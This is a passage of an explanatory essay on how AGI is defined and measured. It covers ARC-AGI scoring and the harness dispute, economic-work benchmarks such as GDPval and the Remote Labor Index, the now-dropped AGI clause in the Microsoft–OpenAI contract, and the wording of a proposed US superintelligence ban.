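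Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced version 3, reports that people need about 30 seconds for a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for a version 2 puzzle. The best AI models scored about 3% on version 2 in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 52.9%, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

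ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, thinks that part of this improvement came from developers training models on similar puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. A company can ask a model to invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. The private test puzzles then resemble puzzles the model was trained on, even though the test puzzles themselves were not in its training data.

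As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a run by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or the colour each digit stands for. Gemini still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches the colours the puzzles use. This is strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on them.

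### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. No one explains what the keys do or how to win. The whole prompt for an AI model is a few sentences long and begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

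A player therefore has to explore, form an idea of how the game works, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games unlike existing video games and each other. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

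Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, accepting a small risk of leaks, and the last 55 for its competition. The public games are easier, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns against treating scores on them as a measure of progress. To make the point, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

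ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that ten members of the public tried each game and at least two of them finished every level. An average person would not necessarily score 100%.

### How ARC Prize calculates a score

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize takes everyone who completed it, ranks them by number of actions, and uses the median player as the baseline (the upper of the middle two if the number is even). If the baseline is h actions and the AI system takes a actions,

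level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Suppose five people complete a level in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions. The baseline is 20. A system that takes 30 actions scores (20/30)², or 44%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. A system that takes 10 would score 400%, but the limit is 115%. A system that never completes the level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

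(The maximum is slightly uncertain. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* limits h/a to 1.15 before squaring, which would allow about 132%, but the text of the same paper gives 115%. So does *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for the games, which reports using the official scorer.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth is worth 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%.

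A score of 7.8% therefore doesn't mean that a system solved 7.8% of the games, though commentators often read it that way. Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* took this score to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten, and said that people reliably score above 90%. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Such a low average is plausible because people who give up on a level score zero on it but don't affect the baseline.

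momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on a discussion forum, accuses ARC Prize of cooking its metrics to make humans look good and AI look bad. The complaint about the human figure is partly fair. At launch the baseline was even stricter, since it was the second-best of the ten players. ARC Prize switched to the median in April 2026 because, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, a single unusually efficient run could set the standard for everyone.

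But AI did so badly at first mostly because it failed to finish levels, not because of the scoring rule. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% can therefore have completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily.

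### Scores from March to September 2026

The scores below are for the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard harness.

| System | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At release, March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of the launch paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the original version put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, and about three months after that its successor scored roughly 18 times as much.

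Researchers disagree about why the early scores were so low. The models receive each frame as text, while people see a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) attributes performance on the games mainly to perception rather than planning. ARC Prize had argued in March that perception was not the limiting factor. It pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without help, but 97.1% with a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few of the public games.

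That result shows that the model could read the frames of that one game. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, and perception, planning or something else could have caused this. If perception was the main obstacle, the low scores partly measured how well models read large grids of symbols and were weaker evidence about learning than ARC Prize supposed.

### The dispute about the harness

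In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the standard harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was. The model reasons privately before each move, but the harness discarded this reasoning after the move, leaving the model with a record of its earlier moves and some brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one turn to the next, and when the record became too long, it used compaction, which replaces it with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says it uses the same settings in its own products.

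This result shows that the settings matter a great deal. Some headlines also presented it as a win over Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30%. The scores don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at the games, because Opus 5's score was for the harder semi-private ones, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 7.8%.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He did not object to general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

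ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

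| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects scores with the Provider Adapter but affects them a lot with the standard harness. Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This is probably because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard score depends heavily on whether the model's reasoning appears where the harness will save it.

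The case for 62.7% as the fair figure is that every company's model gets the same simple interface, so differences between scores come from the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The standard harness gives the model all the information it needs and lets it take notes. A person with a poor memory and a notebook could presumably solve the games this way, so it isn't absurd to expect the same of a general intelligence.

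The argument for using the 99.9% figure is that the human testers kept their train of thought between moves, and the version of Astra that people use as a product normally does too. The 99.9% run, which used the adapter, was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

Chollet's formula seems to support the higher figure as a measure of what the whole system can learn. A harness that contains a strategy for the games adds to the system's priors, so some of the resulting skill comes from the people who wrote it. Keeping the model's own reasoning adds no outside information about the games, and only lets the system draw on experience it has already taken actions to gain.

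The higher figure is misleading, though, when compared with another model's standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

Claude Opus 5 may also have been able to score well above its official 30%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with the company's own harness. The company is reporting on its own product, and presumably used the public games because outsiders can't get the others. But the result suggests that Astra's lead over Opus 5 might be much smaller if both had a good harness.

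### What a score of 99.9% leaves open

*ARC-AGI-3* defined beating the test as matching human action efficiency, on average, across all the private games. Astra, using the Provider Adapter, met this standard on the semi-private half of those games. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says this surprised its staff, who had expected AI to need more exploration than people even in games it eventually solved.

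Even Astra's standard score of 62.7% on the semi-private games may be above the human average. OpenAI estimates that people average 48% on the public games, and if that is about right, the average person would probably score lower on the semi-private ones, which are harder. Astra would then meet a weak threshold for learning games of this kind with either harness. But OpenAI has an interest in the result, and a published human average for the semi-private games would be better evidence.

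ARC Prize nevertheless says that Astra's results do not prove it is AGI, and it had said that even a perfect score would not be proof before anyone came close to one. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are a small sample of those skills. They have fixed rules, a definite way to win and no chance events, whereas someone starting a new job must deal with vague aims, other people and changing rules.

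*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of AGI, makes a similar objection to Chollet's approach, arguing that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This is as good a reason for caution in interpreting Astra's success as it was in interpreting the failure of earlier models, which scored below 1%.

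The test also measures only part of what the definition includes. Counting actions roughly measures a model's experience within the game, but nobody measures the priors it brings to the game. A company could train a model on thousands of invented games, and the model would then need fewer actions on the real ones. Its score would rise, even though skill gained through such training doesn't count as greater intelligence under Chollet's formula.

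There is some evidence that this happened with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder compares its result with the one on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. There Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used. A similar check on Astra would be worth more than another run of the official games. (The human testers also brought priors with them, since many had presumably played video games before.)

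The score also doesn't account for money or computing power. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games. That is about $342 a game, nearly twenty times the $18 a tester earned for a solved game.

So Astra has beaten the test, but nobody has shown that it meets the definition. The problem with this answer is that ARC Prize could keep giving it forever. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", and each time models master one version, the designers make another. This is reasonable as long as they can find new tasks that ordinary people pick up quickly and the best systems don't. If they run out of such tasks, it will be hard to maintain that AI learns less efficiently than people do.

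The next version may change what the series measures, because ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at improving itself. Few of the people it tested at its centre could have passed a test of innovation, and none could have passed a test of recursive self-improvement, because people cannot redesign their own brains. An AI system that failed such tests would fall short of a strong threshold, but it could still be as good as an ordinary person at learning something new.

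## Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns how well a system performs, not how efficiently it learned. The threshold is high, and it seems like something an economist could check.

Testing a system against this definition, though, requires deciding what nearly every word means. An "autonomous" system might finish a task without help or run a whole job. "Humans" could be specialists or people picked at random, and "outperform" could refer to quality alone or to speed and price as well. "Most" could mean most tasks, hours, jobs or wages. "Work" may or may not include physical labor.

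Other versions of the definition differ on some of these points. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a person. That wording leaves out physical work and only requires the system to match people, so it is much easier to meet than the charter's.

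### "Most" in an invented economy

A hypothetical town has 100 workers in four occupations. Each occupation consists of tasks that take equal time, and a machine does some of them better than the people who do them now.

| Occupation | Workers | Yearly pay each | Tasks | Tasks the machine does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 40 | $25,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Builders | 20 | $35,000 | 10 | 2 |
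| Clerks | 30 | $30,000 | 10 | 9 |
| Lawyers | 10 | $150,000 | 20 | 15 |

Whether the machine outperforms people at "most" work depends on what we count.

| What we count | Machine's share | Is that most? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on the lists | 56% | Yes |
| Hours worked | 46.5% | No |
| Wages paid for those hours | 55% | Yes |
| Workers whose whole job it does better | 0% | No |
| Hours worked by clerks and lawyers only | 86% | Yes |

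If we count work by hours, the machine is better at 20% of the work of 60 care workers and builders, 90% of the work of 30 clerks and 75% of the work of 10 lawyers. That equals the work of 12 + 27 + 7.5 = 46.5 workers out of 100. Weighting by wages reverses the result because a lawyer's hour costs six times as much as a care worker's. The last row leaves out the two physical occupations.

Weighting work by its wages seems closest to what "economically valuable" means, but wages change once a machine can do the work. Suppose the machine takes over everything it does better than people, and the price of that work falls to almost nothing. People would then be better at nearly all the work that still paid well, so the machine's own success would stop it from meeting the definition. To avoid this, the weights have to come from a fixed date, preferably before the machine arrived.

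### GDPval and the experts

OpenAI has built a test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), that comes fairly close to the company's own definition. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that account for the most wages, as long as at least 60% of the work is digital. These 44 occupations, from lawyers to audio technicians, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

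Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human professional's, without labels, and chose the better one or called it a tie. (The comparison was not perfectly blind, since xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.)

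Here "humans" means experienced specialists, "work" means work at a computer, and "most" means most tasks. The public set has five tasks from each occupation, so an occupation with few workers counts as much as one with millions.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026 the best result was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham's review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won or tied 71% but won only 50%. It therefore matched or beat the experts on most tasks, which fits Fortune's version of the definition, but it did not *outperform* them on most, which the charter requires.

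Experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, so some of the wins may reflect a grader's taste. The larger limitation is that each prompt contains everything the model needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real workers often have to find out what the task is, and found that models did worse with less context. They also left out tasks that require talking to other people, software specific to a company, or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

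The typical task is also shorter than the average length suggests. The average is about seven hours, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on AI's economic value per unit of energy, gives a median of 2.34 hours for the public tasks. A few long tasks raise the average. The paper also introduces 83 harder tasks from 36 other occupations, with a median of four hours, but its reported results come from the original set.

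For newer models there is a ranking but no comparison with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs models on OpenAI's tasks and compares them with each other, using Elo ratings like those in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has 1600. On the usual Elo formula,

chance that a judge prefers Opus 5.5 = 1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 82%.

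This is a large lead over DeepSeek's model, but it doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 would beat an expert. Opus 5.5 would probably do better than 74%, given how much models have improved since February, but that is a guess until human experts grade its work.

### Whole freelance projects

Models do much worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 complete projects, mostly work that freelancers had already done for pay. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

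The best system managed 2.5% in October 2025. About eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of about one project.)

Better harnesses may account for some of this increase. Brand and Burnham note that the first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. For the newer results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and provided over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work. But more time and software didn't help much by themselves, since Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of harness improvements.

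The best scores in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, though both tests compare AI with professionals. Much of the difference seems to come from the kind of work each test includes. GDPval mostly requires documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D design, video and audio, and excludes back-end programming, because Mazeika and colleagues needed results that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. Neither test fairly samples all remote work, and one that did would probably give a score between the two.

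Work that only looks finished also scores poorly on these projects. In one, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety found that an automated judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. The Center thinks the judge failed partly because it couldn't use the design software well enough to notice such flaws.

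Mazeika and colleagues recorded what each project cost, so they can also weight results by money. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so the cheaper half is worth at most about $24,000 of the $144,000 total. A system that completed only those projects would have an automation rate of 50% but would have done at most a sixth of the work by value.

They also calculate how much AI would reduce the cost of the whole fixed bundle of projects, which avoids the problem of weights that change as prices fall. Suppose two projects cost $200 and $1,000 when people do them, and an AI can complete only the cheaper one, for $50. The automation rate is 50%, but the cost of the bundle falls 12.5%, from $1,200 to $1,050.

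Whether a system outperforms people also depends on price. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, not far below the median freelancer's price. At that price, a client might reasonably prefer the freelancer even if the quality were equal.

Brand and Burnham argue that even near-perfect scores on such tests would not show that AI could take over whole jobs, because someone would still have to plan, assign and check the work. That seems right, so these tests cover only a modest kind of autonomy.

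### Finishing a task and getting most of the way

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The article doesn't explain whether 72.6% is the share of tasks Astra finished or an average that includes partial credit.

A model's score with partial credit can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes. If a model finishes four tasks out of ten and gets 70% of the way through each of the others, it completes 40% of the tasks but scores 82% with partial credit.

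Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows, has results of both kinds. On the 122 tasks of version 1.1, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Astra with a full pass on 42.6% and an average score of 73.1%. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has 45.9% and 77.4%. So both models do "most" of the work with partial credit but not if only finished tasks count. (Business Standard gives Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which matches neither figure and may come from a different version.)

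Full completion is the better measure for a *highly autonomous* system, because partial work still depends on a person. A half-finished tax return can save an accountant time, but the accountant has to work out what is missing.

### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's autonomy by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, then estimates how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires success 80% of the time.

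Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves a model's odds of success, and that its 50% horizon is 16 hours. Its odds are then 1 to 1 on a 16-hour task, 2 to 1 on an 8-hour task and 4 to 1 on a 4-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. An employer who needed 99% reliability could use the model only for tasks of up to about ten minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Testers need enough tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time. When it passes nearly all of them, the results may fit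 a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 60.

These horizons don't apply to all paid work. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the Remote Labor Index and found that models' success was no lower on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing out the notes of a recorded piece of music.

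### From more activity to more output

A lack of large gains in companies' output is weak evidence that AI can't outperform people at most valuable work. Patwardhan and colleagues caution against relying on such evidence because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy after they worked.

Evidence from companies that do use AI is more informative. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

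Perhaps people still had to review the code and decide what to build, which they couldn't do any faster. The additional code may also have been less useful. Either way, the result depends on what we count as the work. AI has greatly increased the amount of coding, but it has had much less effect on the amount of software people use.

Surveys of large companies show a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

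### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology that would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that the wording of OpenAI's charter was too vague for such a contract.

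Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information that the companies had apparently made an undisclosed agreement the year before. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is operational, but it hardly describes general intelligence. A program that only picked stocks could meet it, while a very capable general system might not if competitors sold something similar cheaply.

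According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would declare this too early. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI's (2025) announcement of the new terms did not name the experts or describe the test they would use.

A lot still depended on the panel's decision. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with it until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even if they were AGI.

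This arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms, which also made its licence non-exclusive. The statement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, so Willison had to infer that the trigger was gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that it was.

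### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman ended a press briefing for the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified.

Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account in which Brockman replied that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI.

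A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He and Brockman don't strictly contradict each other, since a vague term, such as "tall", can still apply to clear cases. But Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", so it is hard to treat Astra as a clear case without knowing which definition he had in mind.

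Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI. Khaama Press reports both that he declared AGI had arrived and that he called Astra a major step *toward* AGI, which are different claims. According to Business Standard, he had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, so Astra can't have convinced him. Enthusiasm about AI also helps Nvidia sell chips to AI developers.

Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and complains that his computer still can't automatically get his mother home from the airport. One failed errand doesn't show much about whether AI can do most economically valuable work, but it is reasonable to want a highly autonomous system to handle it.

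TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) objects, more usefully, that OpenAI's launch materials had results for mathematics, hacking and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but none for GDPval, its own test of valuable work. The omission doesn't mean that Astra did badly. Expert grading is expensive, with each comparison taking over an hour, and earlier models had already done well, so OpenAI may have skipped the test. But the omission left Brockman's claim without the most relevant evidence OpenAI could have provided.

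### The charter definition, part by part

No system has been shown to meet the charter definition. By February 2026, seven months before Brockman's announcement, GPT-5.2 had met the easier definition that Fortune attributes to OpenAI, if "most" means most of the short, fully explained computer tasks in GDPval.

| Part of the definition | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforming specialists at short, fully explained computer tasks | GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of GDPval comparisons outright by February 2026 | Met |
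| Completing whole freelance projects as well as a professional | Fable 5 reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in mid-2026 | Not met by the models tested |
| Finishing long professional workflows alone | Astra fully passed 42.6% of Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Met for some workflows, not most |
| Working alone on tasks that take people several days | METR's values are unreliable above 16 hours | Unmeasured for work in general |
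| Physical work | GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave it out | Unmeasured, and impossible for software without a body |
| "Most" work across the economy, by hours or wages | The tests cover selected kinds of computer work | Unmeasured |

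## How laws and bills define the systems they cover

Once its contract with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI, OpenAI could be vague about the term. Lawmakers have less freedom, because US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A company also needs to know before it trains a model whether the law will cover the result.

Most proposals define the systems they cover by how their intelligence compares with people's, how much computing power was used to train them, or whether they have a specific dangerous ability. A few avoid the need for such a definition. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders' bill of March 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centers, regardless of what the machines inside them can do, until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

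### The sponsors' two descriptions of the superintelligence ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The bill was still "forthcoming", according to Sen. Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that nobody had released its full text. The sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the numbers as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and reports that both were in committee after the November midterms. (Lawmakers in Britain have a bill with the same aim, as Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports.)

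The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could get the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, so a company would lose its current model if that model met the definition.

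The sponsors have described that definition in two ways. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an undated one-page summary apparently from the time of the announcement, gives one description. Their release on introducing the bill, which the Florida newspaper Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives the other. In both, a system can qualify either by its general ability or by the threat it poses.

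| | One-page summary | Release on introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Range | "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | "across most domains" |
| Systems that "can easily be modified" to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Threat | Able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | Able to "destroy or disempower humanity" |
| Example of the threat | "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | "overthrowing the federal government" |

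The introduced bill most likely uses "exceeds". The Associated Press received the bill before other outlets, and its report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". The evidence for "most domains" is weaker because it comes only from the release and articles that quote it, such as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

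The release probably does not copy the bill word for word. The AP account includes the phrase "plan and execute", which is in the summary but not in the release. The clause about systems that people can easily modify may therefore still be in the bill too. A court would apply the words of the bill and give little weight to the sponsors' publicity.

### "Match or exceed" and "exceeds"

Suppose we divide human thinking into 50 domains and compare two imaginary AI systems with people in each one.

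| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Domains where it exceeds people | 12 | 20 |
| Domains where it matches people | 10 | 15 |
| Domains where it falls short | 28 | 15 |
| "Match or exceed" in "a broad range" | 22 of 50, so covered | 35 of 50, so covered |
| "Match or exceed" in "most" | 22 of 50, so not covered | 35 of 50, so covered |
| "Exceeds" in "most" | 12 of 50, so not covered | 20 of 50, so not covered |

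The summary's wording covers both systems, because a broad range doesn't have to be a majority and 22 domains is arguably broad enough, but the release's wording covers neither. The row between them uses the wording of an earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

Most writers call a machine that only *matches* people AGI, and superintelligence generally means something beyond that, as Roll Call explains. The summary therefore uses "superintelligence" for a much weaker standard than the word usually implies. The words "or tasks" may weaken the definition further, since a model could do hundreds of different tasks that all belong to a few kinds of office work.

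The summary's wording could easily cover existing systems. GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat specialists in 74% of comparisons on GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. A prosecutor could reasonably call that a broad range of tasks. Anyone who accepts the claim in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence should probably conclude that this wording bans products now on sale.

The same evidence is less useful under the release's wording. GPT-5.2 Pro also won most of the comparisons outright, but only on short, fully explained computer tasks. To show that a system exceeds people across most *domains*, a prosecutor would need results from a fair sample of all domains, and there is no agreed list to sample from.

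The sponsors don't appear to want a ban on today's chatbots. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and talked about medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reports. The plan's structure also suggests this, because if the leading models were already superintelligent, the permanent ban would cover them and the temporary pause would add much less. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The treaty proposed in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more explicit. It aims to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications.

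However, changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" may narrow the ban less than it seems to, because neither description specifies which humans to compare the system with. The average adult knows almost nothing about tax law, organic chemistry or medieval Portuguese, so a good chatbot exceeds the average adult in most specialised subjects. On that comparison, even the release's wording might cover systems that people already use. It almost certainly doesn't cover them if the comparison is with the best human in each field, which is nearer to what Bostrom meant.

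The clause on easy modification may cover changes to a model's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings in the harness. If such changes count as easy modifications, a developer who wants to obey the law has to consider every harness that someone else might build for its model.

### The ban on precursors

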